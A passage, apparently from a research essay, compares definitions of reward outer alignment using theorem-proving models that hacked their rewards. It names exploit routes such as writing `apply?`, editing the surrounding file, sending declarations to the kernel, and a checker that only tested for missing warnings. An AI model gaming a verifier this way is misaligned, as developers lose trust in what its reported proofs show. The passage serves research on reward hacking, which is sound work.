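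V1.5 passes the feedback test, as far as anyone knows, and V2 probably fails it because of one miniF2F proof. LongCat-Flash-Prover fails it by about step 80. These results match what happened to each model, but they come too late to help anyone decide whether to start training.

The definition that relates a reward to a particular AI fits this evidence best. Under it, alignment depends on which exploits a given prover could reach, and the cases differ mainly in whether the prover could write `apply?`, edit the surrounding file or send declarations to the kernel, and in how often it got stuck on statements it couldn't prove honestly. A developer can examine all of these before training. The ideal-checker definition is the least helpful here, because it counts DeepSeek's reward as outer aligned even though the program that computed the reward checked only that there was no warning.
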